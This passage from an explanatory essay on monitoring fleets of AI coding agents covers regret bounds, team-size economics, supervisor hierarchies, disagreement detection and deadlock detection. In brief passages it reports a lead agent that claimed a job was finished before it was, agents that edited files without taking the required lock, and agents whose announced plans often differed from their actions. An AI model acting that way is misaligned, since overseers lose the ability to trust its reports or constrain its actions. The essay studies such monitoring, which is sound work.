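Without steps 1 and 3, this is a standard method called posterior sampling. The random draw makes the agent explore, since it sometimes acts on a possibility it considers unlikely and finds out whether it is true. In a companion paper, *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Arumugam and Van Roy point out that the classic Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can carry out step 1 if the list of simplified environments is finite.

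The guarantee concerns regret, the total reward that the agent forgoes compared with acting optimally from the start. It comes in two forms. If the designer fixes the tolerated loss D, the agent looks for the simplest model within it, and

expected regret ≤ √(Γ · K · R(D)) + 2KH√D.

If the designer instead fixes a capacity of R bits, the agent looks for the best model that fits, and

expected regret ≤ √(Γ · K · R) + 2KH√(D(R)).

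The first term in each is the loss from learning the simplified environment. It grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The second term is the loss from simplifying, which stays the same in every episode.

Suppose an episode has 10 steps, √D is 0.01, Γ is 100 and R(D) is 50 (about 72 bits, since the formulas use natural logarithms). After 10,000 episodes, the bound allows an average loss per episode of up to 0.71 from learning and 0.2 from simplification. After a million episodes, the learning part falls to 0.07, while the simplification part stays at 0.2. A supervisor that will oversee a fleet only briefly should therefore simplify more than one that will oversee it for years.

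The bound is uninformative once √D reaches 0.5, because its second term is then H per episode, and no agent can lose more than that.

It also relies on the assumption that the information ratio has an upper limit, Γ. This ratio is the square of the agent's expected loss in an episode divided by the information it gains, so it would have no limit if the agent could go on losing reward while learning nothing. Arumugam and Van Roy leave it to future work to prove that the limit exists.

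### When the environment is a fleet

One of Arumugam and Van Roy's examples somewhat resembles a fleet. An agent acts in N separate environments at once, and every action applies to all of them, as when a supervisor slows every agent equally. The first environment offers rewards of up to 1, the second up to 1/2, the third up to 1/3, and so on. Ordinary posterior sampling keeps trying to learn about all N. If some loss is acceptable, their new algorithm can concentrate on the first few.

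How much this saves depends on how quickly the stakes fall from one agent to the next. If the twenty coding agents mattered in these proportions, the first five would account for 63% of the total at stake and the first ten for 81%. Ignoring the other ten would leave out 19%, which is not negligible. A supervisor would save much more if two or three agents worked on the payment system and the rest on documentation.

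The environments in the example don't affect each other, but coding agents share a quota and two locks. An agent doing low-stakes documentation work may hold the merge lock while a payment fix waits. An agent's importance to the supervisor depends on what it can block, so ranking agents by the value of their own work is a poor way to decide which to leave out.

Giving the supervisor more ways to intervene can also increase the number of bits its model needs. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that a wider set of policies and value functions never reduces the number of bits needed for a given tolerance. Their main regret bound requires the set to include every deterministic policy. The bound therefore doesn't cover a supervisor that saves bits by considering only two or three responses, though such a supervisor may still perform well.

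They also offer a simpler loss measure that compares only the long-run values of actions under optimal behaviour. With finitely many states, this improves the regret bound, which then grows with the square root of the number of states instead of the number itself. For 95 trillion joint states, the square root is still nearly ten million.

A fleet may not meet the proofs' other assumptions. The proofs assume that the environment's rules stay fixed, but a coding agent may behave differently after its provider updates its language model. They also assume that the learner sees the current state, which a supervisor has to infer from an agent's behaviour. Exploration could also waste agents' work. If the supervisor draws a possibility in which quiet agents have usually hung, it will spend an episode restarting agents that are thinking.

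The most serious difficulty is that the algorithm reduces what the agent learns but not what it has to compute. Steps 2 and 6 use beliefs about the full environment, and a supervisor that could store and update those for twenty agents would have little need to simplify. Arumugam and Van Roy do not resolve how to run the method on large problems. A more realistic use may be for a designer with plenty of computing power to work out in advance what a limited supervisor should track.

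The amount an agent can send matters as well as the supervisor's memory, because the agent may distinguish situations that the supervisor merges. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, proves that some of the sender's intent is lost if the sender has only R bits a step and one of the receiver's categories covers more than 2^R of the sender's. If an agent can be waiting for five different reasons and its supervisor has only the label "waiting", a two-bit message can separate at most four of them. This worst case may overstate how many bits are usually needed, because situations don't all come up equally often. In Nixon's experiments, the necessary rate was up to 19 times lower than a simple count of categories suggests.

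### Losses that nobody listed

All of these methods find the best description for a given measure of loss, so they can't correct a measure that leaves something out. Suppose that, in 1% of minutes, one of the coding agents merges work based on outdated code, causing a loss of 200 if nobody notices. The expected loss is 2.0 a minute, more than from overload and stuck agents combined. If the designer hasn't thought of this problem, the method will still select the report on overload and put the remaining loss at 0.3 a minute, when it is actually 2.3. Reporting outdated merges instead would reduce it to 1.3, even though that report carries only 0.081 bits, the least of the three.

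Arumugam and Van Roy's algorithm learns the rewards from experience, so it could learn that outdated merges are harmful if the harm lowered its reward. But somebody has to decide what counts towards the reward. The agents that built a web browser for Cursor were told to implement the specifications and fix bugs. Lin had assumed that they would also keep the browser reasonably fast, but they did so only after they were given explicit instructions and enforced time limits.

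The method also allows a simplified model that is nearly perfect most of the time and disastrous once in a while, because it only holds the expected loss to D. A designer who fears rare disasters can assign them a much higher loss, but this again requires knowing what they are.

A supervisor can get some protection by using part of its capacity to look at things it has no reason to look at. In the example, it could give up its report on overload in one minute out of twenty and read a random stretch of an agent's trace instead. This would raise its losses by an average of 0.05 a minute. If one look were enough to recognise an outdated merge, it would find one about every 2,000 minutes, or 33 hours. That is slow, but it would never find the problem from the report on overload alone.

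### When do deeper models pay?

A supervisor can also use its capacity to model agents more deeply, by representing what they expect of one another. In *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy* (1998), José Vidal and Edmund Durfee tested when this is worthwhile by simulating a market in which five buyers requested bids for a good from eight sellers. Each seller always delivered the same quality, and higher quality cost more to produce. They ran each mix of agents 100 times, with 10,000 auctions per run.

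Even the sellers that modeled other agents had to leave things out. With just ten possible prices, a full record of every combination of bids and buyers would have had 500 million entries, so the sellers kept a separate history for each competitor and buyer.

When all the sellers offered the same quality and none of the buyers modeled them, prices stabilized. A seller that predicted its competitors' bids (a 1-level seller) then did no better than sellers that learned which prices had been profitable (0-level sellers). As the sellers' qualities diverged, prices became more volatile, and the share of auctions the 1-level seller won rose roughly linearly with that volatility. Vidal and Durfee define volatility as the share of auctions in which the price changed from the previous auction.

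Their explanation is that a 1-level seller learns faster because it sees every competitor's bid and can learn from each one, while a 0-level seller has to try out prices and wait to see the profits. Both have time to learn what they need in a stable market, but in a volatile one the 0-level seller's knowledge is out of date before it becomes useful.

The 1-level seller lost its advantage when the buyers began to model sellers. It still assumed that buyers knew nothing about quality and tried to overcharge them, so it earned less than a 0-level seller that had the same goods but no model of the buyers. The advantage also shrank as more sellers adopted 1-level models. When there were more than four 1-level sellers, a 0-level seller earned more than a comparable 1-level one.

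A 2-level seller, which modeled how its competitors predicted each other, won the overwhelming majority of auctions, even against some sellers with slightly better goods. But Vidal and Durfee gave it perfect models, so the result shows how much such models could help and is weak evidence of how much a seller would gain from models it had to learn.

A supervisor isn't competing with its agents, so the profit results don't apply directly. The finding about volatility probably does, because it concerns how quickly different kinds of knowledge go out of date. If agent 5 nearly always merges once its tests pass, a simple count of past cases will predict it well. If its habits change whenever agent 9 changes course, the count will always lag behind, and a model of how agent 5 responds to agent 9 may be worth the extra capacity. To estimate how stable each agent's habits are, a supervisor could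 simply record how often the agent departs from its usual pattern.

### Fewer agents per supervisor

A supervisor can oversee fewer agents instead of using a coarser model. Ray (2025) analyses this choice in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, using a model from economics. A designer sees only a noisy measure of the total output of n agents, not how much effort each one makes. The variance of the noise is G(n)σ², and Ray assumes that G(n) grows faster than n. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a bonus of b for every unit of measured output. The parameters c and r represent how much the agents dislike effort and uncertain pay, respectively.

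If the team's size is fixed and a unit of output is worth q, the best bonus is

b = q / (1 + r · c · G(n) · σ²).

More noise makes pay more uncertain, and the designer has to compensate the agents for that, so it is better to offer a smaller bonus. If the designer can also change the team's size, Ray proves that the best size falls as measurement gets noisier. The best bonus falls less than it would with a fixed team. It doesn't change at all if, and only if, the noise follows a power law, G(n) = A·n^γ with γ greater than 1. In that case,

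n = (1 / ((γ − 1) · A · r · c · σ²))^(1/γ) and b = q(γ − 1)/γ.

Suppose γ = 2, A = 1, and the other values make twenty the best number of agents, so that the best bonus is half of q. If the variance of the noise quadruples, the designer should cut the team to ten and keep the bonus at half of q. With all twenty agents, the best bonus would fall to a fifth of q, and the team of ten would earn 25% more profit than the team of twenty. An exponent of about 2 would make sense if most of the noise came from agents getting in each other's way, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

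Ray then adds a supervisor that can reduce the noise by spending resources on monitoring. With γ = 2, halving the cost of monitoring doubles the best team size. Under the power law, hiring the supervisor gives a net benefit only if it makes a larger team worthwhile.

The theorem assumes identical agents, and Ray doesn't expect the bonus to stay exactly constant without that assumption. A bigger problem for coding agents is that noise reduces profit in this model only because agents dislike uncertain pay. If r is zero, the formula sets no limit on the team's size, however poorly the designer can measure its work. Ray suggests that r could stand for limits on an agent's computing budget or for a preference for safety. But the model leaves out a more direct problem with noise, that a supervisor of coding agents may not notice when something goes wrong. The model supports the general idea that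 a designer should respond to poor measurement with a smaller team, but a programmer can't use the formula to decide how many agents to run.

### Supervisors of supervisors

Several supervisors can keep a large fleet running if each takes a small group. This shrinks the models dramatically. The table counts the joint states for each supervisor, with five states per agent, and how many of the 190 pairs of agents fall within one group:

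| Groups | Joint states for each supervisor | Pairs within a group | Pairs split between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 group of 20 | about 95 trillion | 190 | 0 |
| 2 groups of 10 | 9,765,625 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 groups of 5 | 3,125 | 40 | 150 |
| 10 groups of 2 | 25 | 10 | 180 |

If two supervisors split the fleet, each could easily store its half, but more than half of the pairs of agents would have no supervisor in common. If agents 3 and 8 were in different halves and deadlocked, each supervisor would see one waiting agent and have no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

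Adding a supervisor above the other two helps only if they pass the right information up, because the top supervisor can't recover what their reports leave out. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Here X is the state of the agents, Y is the reports, and Z is what the top supervisor concludes from them. If each group reports "one agent waiting", the top supervisor knows that two agents are waiting but can't tell whether they are in a deadlock or a queue.

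Cursor adopted a hierarchy after a single agent in charge failed. That agent had to plan, explore the code, create tasks, check on the workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when the job was finished. It paused at random, stopped running workers, did the work itself, and claimed to be done before it was. Lin concludes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agent had too many roles at once.

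In the final design of planners and workers, a root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code and doesn't know which agents pick up its tasks. Subplanners take full charge of parts of the project and can create their own subplanners. When a worker finishes, it sends a single report to the planner that requested the work. The report covers what the worker did and any concerns, surprises or departures from the plan.

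These reports are lossy compression, and so are the agents' notes, which the agents must regularly rewrite rather than extend. Because the reports include concerns and surprises, a worker can pass on a problem that its planner never thought to ask about. This partly solves the problem of losses that nobody listed, as long as the worker notices that something is wrong.

The fleet that built the browser needed no human intervention once it had started and made up to about 1,000 commits an hour, but this meant accepting a steady rate of errors. When Lin required every commit to be correct, one small mistake could halt the whole system, because many agents tried to fix it and overwrote each other's work. Lin then let small errors through, because other agents soon fixed them, and suggests a final clean-up before release. Cursor also accepted that agents would sometimes edit the same file at once.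 Such tolerance may be sensible for a program still under construction, but it would be dangerous for agents that make payments or change live systems.

Conflicts between branches of the hierarchy were harder to tolerate, such as the three separate SQL packages in the old fleet's version of SQLite. Lin describes the remedy in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Planners now have to make design decisions themselves before they delegate, and ensure that no two branches have to decide the same question. When two workers' changes collide, a neutral agent merges them, because the workers tended to overwrite each other's changes or abandon their own.

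Some files also grew very large because many agents each added a little and nobody was responsible for the total. Workers can now flag such a file, which blocks further commits to it until another agent splits it. The new fleet kept to nine packages, compared with 54 for the old one, and the new fleet's most contested file had 47 conflicts. Cursor changed many things at once, so we can't tell from these figures how much each remedy contributed.

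Lin thinks the hierarchy works mainly because it saves context. The planner's context window never fills up with details of the code, and each worker can use its whole window for one narrow task. The hierarchy also makes it possible to pay for a more capable model only in the planner role. Using GPT-5.5 for every role cost $10,565, while using Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 for workers cost $1,339, with similar quality. Lin doesn't report a test of strong workers under a weak planner.

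Results from He and colleagues give some reason for caution about saving money on the agents that write the reports. On questions about medical records, enlarging the summariser from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters improved accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the model that read the summaries from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by at most 12%. Cursor's workers mostly wrote code that a compiler and tests could check, but weak reporters might do much more damage in a hierarchy where the upper levels had only the reports to go on.

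## Can a supervisor watch the relations between agents instead of each agent?

If two supervisors split the twenty coding agents between them, neither can recognise a deadlock between an agent in one group and an agent in the other, because the problem is in how the two agents relate, and neither is doing anything wrong on its own. A supervisor could therefore represent relations directly and keep very little information about individual agents. For example, whether agents 5 and 9 are using the same version of the interface is a single yes/no fact, however complicated the two agents are.

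In work published in 2000, Kaminka and Tambe took this approach to the monitoring selectivity problem, the problem of how much an agent must observe of others to monitor them effectively. Their work long predates language-model agents, but their theorems give conditions under which a supervisor can trust its alarms even when it is unsure what its agents are doing.

### Helicopters that lost each other

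Kaminka and Tambe helped develop simulated helicopter pilots for ModSAF, a virtual battlefield used in military training. In one mission, three helicopters had to fly to a fixed point, where two attackers would land while a scout flew ahead to look for the enemy. A sensor failed on one attacker, so it never detected the point and flew on with the scout. In another run, the scout found the enemy and radioed the attackers to join it. One attacker didn't receive the message and stayed behind indefinitely while the other two carried on.

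They collected dozens of similar reports from the helicopters and from a team of simulated football players. The agents didn't notice the mistake in any of these cases. Each assumed that the others were following the same plan, since nobody had told it otherwise. By a preliminary count, more than 30% of all reported failures involved a broken relation between agents.

Human observers usually spotted these failures quickly, even without knowing the cause, because it looks odd when one attacker lands and the other keeps flying. Constant radio contact was impractical because the pilots were in hostile territory, the messages would have used too much bandwidth, and sometimes the radio itself had failed.

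### Guessing plans and counting agreement

The method that Kaminka and Tambe devised works much as those observers did. The designer marks certain plans as team plans, which every member should carry out together. The helicopters have four:

| Team plan | What the scout does | What the attackers do |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the route | flies | fly |
| Wait at the point | flies ahead | land |
| Halt on orders | lands | land |
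| Join the scout | lands | fly |

For each agent, the monitor lists every plan that fits the agent's visible behaviour. It then combines these guesses into hypotheses about the whole team and ranks them by coherence:

coherence = number of agents / number of different plans among them.

Suppose all three helicopters have reached the point and are correctly following the waiting plan. An outside observer sees the scout in the air, so the scout may be flying the route or waiting. Each attacker is on the ground, so it may be waiting or have halted on orders. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations:

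| Combinations | How many | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| All three are waiting | 1 | 3/1 = 3 |
| The team is split between two plans | 5 | 3/2 = 1.5 |
| Each helicopter has a different plan | 2 | 3/3 = 1 |

The monitor picks the combination with the highest coherence, which here has all three agents waiting, so it raises no alarm. This rule makes sense if the agents are trying to work together, because they should then agree more often than they disagree.

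Suppose one attacker has missed the waypoint and is still flying the route. It sees the other attacker on the ground. No agent lands while flying the route, so every possible combination of their plans contains a disagreement, and the monitor raises an alarm.

It can then look for the cause by inferring what each agent believes. An agent stops flying the route when it detects the point, sees the enemy or receives an order to halt, so an agent still flying the route believes that none of these has happened. An agent starts to wait only after it detects the point. The two attackers therefore disagree about whether they have reached the point, and the one that missed it can adopt its teammate's belief and land.

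### Sound or complete, but not both

Detection is sound if every alarm is a real failure, and complete if every real failure raises an alarm. Kaminka and Tambe prove that a single monitor that prefers the most coherent combination of guesses about the agents' plans is sound under two conditions. The team must be simple, meaning that it has no sub-teams with different team plans, and the monitor's guesses must always include each agent's true plan. If all the agents are following the same plan, the monitor's options then include the combination in which they all follow it, which has the highest possible coherence. The monitor picks that combination, or another in which all the agents agree, and raises no alarm.

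Under the same conditions, a monitor that picks the least coherent combination is complete, meaning it detects every disagreement between the agents. If the agents disagree, the true combination contains a disagreement, so the monitor picks a combination with at least that much disagreement.

No fixed rule based on coherence alone can be right in every case. Suppose an agent behaves identically under two plans, and the monitor is following one of them. The monitor has the same list of combinations whether or not the agent shares the monitor's plan, so a fixed rule makes the same choice in both cases and is wrong in one. Any model that fails to distinguish two situations that call for different choices has the same problem.

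Kaminka and Tambe tested the rules on all eight ways the three helicopters can notice or miss the point. The team disagrees in six of these cases and agrees in the two where all three notice the point or all three miss it.

| Monitor and rule | Disagreements detected, out of 6 | False alarms, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, most coherent | 4 | 0 |
| One attacker, least coherent | 6 | 2 |
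| The scout, most coherent | 6 | 0 |

An attacker can also apply both rules. If they agree on whether there is a failure, they are correct. If they disagree, the attacker has to check, for example by asking. In the helicopter tests, it had to check in four of eight cases, whereas a monitor using only the least coherent combination would have had to check all eight. A supervisor of coding agents could also apply both rules and ask questions only when they disagree.

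### Agents that watch one another

The scout did better than the attacker because it could see whether the attackers were following the route or waiting. They fly when following the route and land when waiting. The scout flies in both cases, so the attackers can't tell which it is doing.

An agent that behaves visibly differently under two plans is a key agent for that pair. In the table of helicopter plans, any two rows differ in at least one column, so every pair of plans has a key agent. Kaminka and Tambe prove that detection is both sound and complete if:

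- The team is simple, and every pair of its team plans has at least one key agent.
- Every member watches all the key agents.
- The true plan is always among each member's guesses.
- Every member prefers the most coherent combination.

When every member of a team monitors, at least one notices any disagreement, and nobody raises a false alarm. This is consistent with the limit on a single monitor, which is certain only of its own plan. In a team where everyone monitors, each member contributes certainty about its own plan.

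Suppose the twenty coding agents have to switch together from an old interface to a new one. An agent that writes documentation may behave the same way before and after the switch, but an agent that calls the interface in its code behaves differently, which makes it a key agent. If every agent checks those calls against the interface it believes is current, at least one will notice any split in the fleet, and the supervisor only has to receive the complaints.

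A supervisor with complete traces doesn't need to guess plans and can measure how long disagreements last. Kaminka and Tambe did this with two versions of their simulated football team, in matches against the same opponent. They timed each disagreement from when the first player in a group changed plan until the whole group agreed again. In the 1997 team, the defenders took an average of 57.5 time steps to agree again without communication and 6.8 with it. In the 1998 team, whose players were better at observing the field, the defenders took 13.0 and 4.0.

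Switching off communication also worsened the 1997 team's average goal difference, from −3.38 to −4.36. The 1998 team's average worsened from −1.53 to −2.13, but that drop could be due to chance. So agents that observe their surroundings well may need to hear less from one another. For coding agents, a supervisor could measure the time between the first use of a new interface and the last use of the old one.

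### A correct alarm with the wrong explanation

A monitor can detect a disagreement even if it is mistaken about what the agents are doing. In one of the helicopter tests, the scout had found the enemy and switched to the joining plan, but neither attacker received its message, and both stayed on the ground. The scout couldn't tell whether they were waiting or had halted on orders. "Both waiting" and "both halted" each had a coherence of 1.5, so the scout picked one at random, "both halted".

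This was wrong, but the alarm was correct, because neither plan matched the scout's own. The diagnosis failed because the scout was trying to explain a halt that had never happened. Throughout their tests, Kaminka and Tambe found that a wrong guess about the plans was often enough to detect a problem but never enough to diagnose it. A supervisor can therefore learn from a coarse model that it should intervene without learning how. Repeating the message would have solved the problem in this case, but it would not have helped attackers that really had been ordered to halt.

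### When everyone agrees and nothing happens

In another test the scout never identified the enemy, perhaps through its own fault or because there was no enemy to find, and all three helicopters kept waiting. They made no progress, but they agreed with one another, so no relation was broken and the monitor had nothing to detect. The monitor would also detect nothing if all three missed the waypoint and flew on together.

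Fleets of coding agents can fail like this too. When Cursor's agents kept to small, safe changes, a check for disagreement might well have found nothing wrong. Lin reports that even Cursor's later system of planners and workers needed periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision. Periodic fresh starts don't require anyone to detect that a fleet is stuck, but they also interrupt fleets that are working well.

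Comparing agents that have the same role reveals some of these failures. One helicopter pilot misread its mission and hovered over the base while its teammates flew off. All three had selected the same team plan, but the stranded pilot could see that a teammate of the same rank was moving and it was not. Kaminka and Tambe caution that someone has to define what counts as similar for each new task, and that a difference isn't always a failure.

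This kind of comparison would pick out agent 12 if it were stuck in a loop, but it would miss a provider slowdown that made all twenty agents resend their calls, because they would still resemble one another. So a supervisor that watches relations also needs some measure of progress towards the goal. Kaminka and Tambe cite an experiment by Lynne Parker on keeping a group of robots in formation, in which the most fault-tolerant strategy was to monitor both relations and progress.

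### Checking thousands of agents at once

The number of possible combinations of plans grows exponentially with the size of the team. If each agent has two possible plans, three helicopters have eight combinations and twenty coding agents have about a million. *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents* (Kaminka and Bowling, 2002) describes an algorithm called YOYO that avoids this growth by representing only the states in which the team agrees.

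When a team should share one plan, the monitor checks whether any plan is possible for every agent. In the example with all three helicopters waiting, the scout's possible plans are {route, wait} and each attacker's are {wait, halt}. "Wait" is in all three sets, so the team may agree. When the scout is following the joining plan and the attackers are on the ground, the sets are {join}, {wait, halt} and {wait, halt}. No plan is in all three, so the team must disagree. The monitor can check this by going through the agents once, without listing combinations of plans.

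YOYO also handles teams with sub-teams. It keeps a tree of plans and a tree of teams, and links each plan to the team that should carry it out. For example, all football players should stop when the referee interrupts the game, but during play the forwards should attack while the defenders defend. When the monitor observes a player, YOYO marks each plan as matching or not matching what the player is doing, and passes these marks up the tree to the plans of the larger team. If every plan that remains for a team is marked both ways, its members disagree. Suppose a defender has stopped for an interruption and sees a forward running towards goal. The forward's attack implies that play is going on, so the two players disagree about a plan that the whole team should share.

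With N agents and L plans in the tree, YOYO's running time is of order N · L², so doubling the number of agents only doubles the time. Kaminka and Bowling compared YOYO with RESL, an earlier method that keeps a separate set of guesses for each agent. With 3,000 simulated agents, RESL took 400 to 650 seconds of processor time and YOYO took less than half a second. YOYO's advantage comes mostly from cases where an observation fits more than one plan. When each observation fitted only one plan, RESL's running time also grew in proportion to the number of agents.

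YOYO is fast because it leaves out every state of disagreement, but as a result an alarm shows only that the team disagrees, not which agents are involved or how widely they are split. Because YOYO looks for possible agreement, a single monitor running it raises no false alarms but can miss some disagreements. A supervisor could run YOYO all the time and examine individual agents only after an alarm. *Coordination diagnostic algorithms for teams of situated agents* (2011) takes a related approach to the later stage, reducing the work by diagnosing a few representative agents instead of the whole team.

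### How many agents does somebody have to watch?

The guarantee for teams whose members watch one another requires many monitoring links. Suppose five of the twenty coding agents are key agents for the switch to the new interface. If every agent has to watch all the key agents, the fifteen others need 15 × 5 = 75 links and the five key agents need 5 × 4 = 20 to watch each other, for a total of 95.

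Kaminka and Bowling prove that, for a given pair of plans, each non-key agent needs to watch only one key agent. The key agents must still all watch each other. This reduces the total for one pair of plans to 15 + 20 = 35 links.

Kaminka and Bowling checked thousands of game situations and found that the football players, who could typically see only two or three teammates, met even this condition in only about 5% of them. They suspected that it would be enough for each key agent to watch, or be watched by, one other key agent. The players would have met that condition in more than 70% of the situations, and it would need only 19 links among twenty agents, the fewest that can connect them all. Kaminka (2009), in *Detecting Disagreements in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Teams*, still lists this as a conjecture.

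Kaminka proves that a single monitor watching only the key agents will detect every disagreement it would detect by watching the whole team. In the worst case, every agent is a key agent, so the monitor has to watch all of them.

The proof also assumes that the monitor belongs to the team and compares its own plan with those of the other agents. An outside supervisor has no such plan. If it assigned the agents their plan, it can use that instead, but then it is checking whether they follow its instructions. If the agents chose the plan themselves, the supervisor has to compare them with each other, and the proof no longer guarantees that watching only the key agents is enough.

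An agent can become a key agent by reporting its plan, which removes the ambiguity. The designer of a fleet can therefore look for pairs of plans that look the same from outside and require a report only when an agent starts one of them. Twenty agents that report only at these few points communicate far less than they would if they reported all the time.

### When doing the same thing is the failure

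Some relations require agents to do different things. In one of the helicopter missions, the pilots take turns rising from behind a hill to fire, and no two should fire at once. This is mutual exclusion, the condition a lock enforces. Carlini's sixteen coding agents broke a similar relation when they all fixed the same bug and overwrote each other's work.

Kaminka and Tambe show that the guarantees for a single monitor reverse when agents are supposed to be doing different things. Suppose agents 5 and 9 should be working on different bugs, but both are editing a file involved in bugs A and B, so the supervisor can't tell which bug either is fixing. A supervisor that prefers the most coherent combinations will assume both agents are on the same bug and raise an alarm. It will never miss duplicated work but will sometimes raise false alarms. A supervisor that prefers the least coherent combinations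 will assume the agents are on different bugs and raise an alarm only if the evidence rules that out. Its alarms will always be right, but it will miss some duplicated work.

| Relation | Most coherent combination | Least coherent combination |
|---|---|---|
| Agents should share a plan | sound | complete |
| Agents should have different plans | complete | sound |

As before, the true plans must be among the supervisor's guesses. The result for teams that watch one another is harder to extend to this case, because it depends on key agents, whose behaviour can prove that two agents are following different plans. Here the monitor has to prove that two agents are following the same plan. Kaminka and Tambe left this problem open.

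A supervisor with a reliable record of which agent holds each lock avoids the uncertainty, because it can check whether two agents hold the same exclusive resource instead of inferring it from their behaviour.

### Finding a deadlock as a cycle

The same record is enough to find deadlocks. Draw a point for each agent, and an arrow from one agent to another if it is waiting for something the other holds. This is a wait-for graph. Suppose the lock table for the coding agents contains these entries:

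| Lock | Held by | Requested by |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | agent 3 | agents 5, 8 and 9 |
| Test database | agent 8 | agent 3 |

The arrows are 5 → 3, 8 → 3, 9 → 3 and 3 → 8. The supervisor starts with any waiting agent and follows the arrows. From agent 5 it goes to agent 3, then to agent 8, and then back to agent 3. This is a cycle, so agents 3 and 8 are deadlocked. Agents 5 and 9 are waiting for agent 3 but are not part of the cycle, so restarting either of them would not break the deadlock. Restarting agent 3 or agent 8 would, and the supervisor can choose whichever has less unsaved work.

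If agents 3 and 8 were instead both waiting for agent 12 to finish merging, the arrows would be 3 → 12 and 8 → 12. Agent 12 isn't waiting for anyone, so both paths end there and the supervisor can leave the queue alone.

If each agent waits for at most one lock at a time, the graph has at most one arrow per agent, so the supervisor can check the whole fleet in about twenty steps by marking the agents it has already visited. The lock table takes at most 41 bits, because each agent is requesting one of two locks or neither, and each lock has one of twenty holders or none. The supervisor doesn't need the table of 95 trillion joint states or to know why agent 3 wants the database.

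The method doesn't need a model of the agents' reasoning because the outcome no longer depends on that reasoning. Agent 3 can't continue until agent 8 releases the database, and agent 8 can't release it until agent 3 releases the merge lock. But this is true only if each agent keeps its lock while it waits. A language-model agent might stop waiting after five minutes and release everything it holds, which would end the cycle. A supervisor that knows about such time limits could let them pass before it restarts any agent.

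A cycle is also weaker evidence of deadlock when there are several copies of a resource. Suppose agent 3 is waiting for either of two test databases, one held by agent 8 and the other by agent 14, which is running normally. The graph still contains the cycle between agents 3 and 8, but agent 14 will soon finish, agent 3 will take its database, and both agents in the cycle will be able to continue. Waiting for the shared call quota is similar, because an agent can continue as soon as any of the others uses fewer calls. No particular agent is holding it up, so the supervisor needs to know the total number of calls.

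Several systems for current agents use wait-for graphs. In *SyncPlan*, a coordinator writes a plan that includes instructions to wait for other agents. At every time step, a program searches the graph for cycles and requests a new plan from the coordinator if it finds one. A supervisor without a lock table has to infer the arrows. *STCLocker* (2025) does this for self-driving cars, where a tester sees only how the vehicles move. It draws an arrow when one car has stopped and appears to be waiting for another. With coding agents, a supervisor might draw an arrow from an idle agent to agent 9 if the idle agent's last message asked agent 9 for a review. That would be a guess, and a wrong arrow could create a false cycle or hide a real one.

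A designer can also make cycles impossible. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep while they wait for replies. When agent 3 asks agent 8 a question, agent 8 wakes up and stops waiting for its own reply. Agent 8 is then waiting for no one, so the new arrow can't complete a cycle. This works for questions because an agent can set its own question aside to answer another agent's. It wouldn't be enough for a lock, because agent 8 would still be holding the database after waking.

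A wait-for graph doesn't reveal agents that wait for no good reason, as Claude Opus 4.5 often did in the dining-philosophers tests by Hasan and BusiReddyGari. A supervisor would need to measure progress to catch such waiting, as it would with the helicopters that waited forever.

### Do language-model agents meet the assumptions?

The theorems about disagreement require the monitor's guesses to include the agent's true plan. This was reasonable for the helicopters, whose designers had written all the plans. But a language-model agent makes up its plan as it goes, so the supervisor can't list every possibility in advance. If agents 5 and 9 have both adopted a design that isn't on the supervisor's list, the supervisor may match their work to two different designs on the list and raise a false alarm, so soundness is no longer guaranteed.

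The assumption is more plausible if the supervisor asks about a narrow feature instead of a whole plan. Kaminka points out that the theorems apply to any feature of an agent's state, including its beliefs. For example, the question "Which version of the interface is this agent using?" has only a few possible answers, and a program can often find the answer in the code the agent writes. So a supervisor of language-model agents might do better to check whether the agents agree on a few specific facts than to try to recognise what each one is planning.

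Someone also has to decide where the agents must agree. In most coding fleets, nearly all the differences are intentional because each worker has a different task. Cursor's workers don't coordinate with each other, so a general check for disagreement would be useless there. A supervisor could instead check for agreement on the design decisions that Cursor's agents record in shared documents. Requiring agreement on everything would be a mistake, since Lin found that too much structure makes a fleet fragile, while too little leads to conflicts and duplicated work.

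The assumption that reports are accurate is the hardest to defend. Kaminka and Tambe allow a monitor to learn agents' plans from either behaviour or messages, but a false report removes the true plan from the monitor's list of possible plans. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's experiment using Gemini 2.5 Flash, players exchanged three rounds of messages before each move and then did what they had announced 76.2% of the time. If each report were independently correct at that rate, all five players' reports would be correct in only 26% of turns, and all the reports from a fleet of twenty agents would be correct in 0.4%.

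These failures aren't necessarily dishonest, since a player may have changed its plan after hearing from the others. The group never deadlocked in those episodes, so the messages were accurate enough for coordination, but they would be a poor basis for an alarm that has to be right every time. Newer models may keep to their announcements more often, but the chance that all the reports are correct still falls quickly as the fleet grows. If each report has a 99% chance of being correct, twenty reports are all correct only 82% of the time.

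It is therefore safer to check relations against records that the agents don't write, such as the lock table or the history of changes to the code. A program that grants locks records who holds them, whatever the agents say. But it can't detect an agent that changes a file without taking the lock, as some of Cursor's agents did, unless the program can also refuse the change.

### Checking relations between today's agents

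Recent work mostly checks fixed rules about messages and events instead of guessing agents' plans. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a program that sits between negotiating agents and checks each message against invariants, which are conditions that should always hold. One invariant might be that no agent accepts an offer nobody has made. Model checking, the classical alternative, tries to prove that a property holds in every state the system could reach. Checking messages as they arrive is fast enough for a live system, but it can find only violations that actually occur.

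A more ambitious method comes from Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*. Bollig's example has a test agent, a security agent and a committer, which decides whether to merge a change. The committer may merge only if both checks concern the same version of the code as the proposal. The tests must also have passed, with no later failure that the committer knows of, and the security scan must meet the same standard. The rule for the tests is

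(status ≠ failed and status ≠ pending) S (status = passed),

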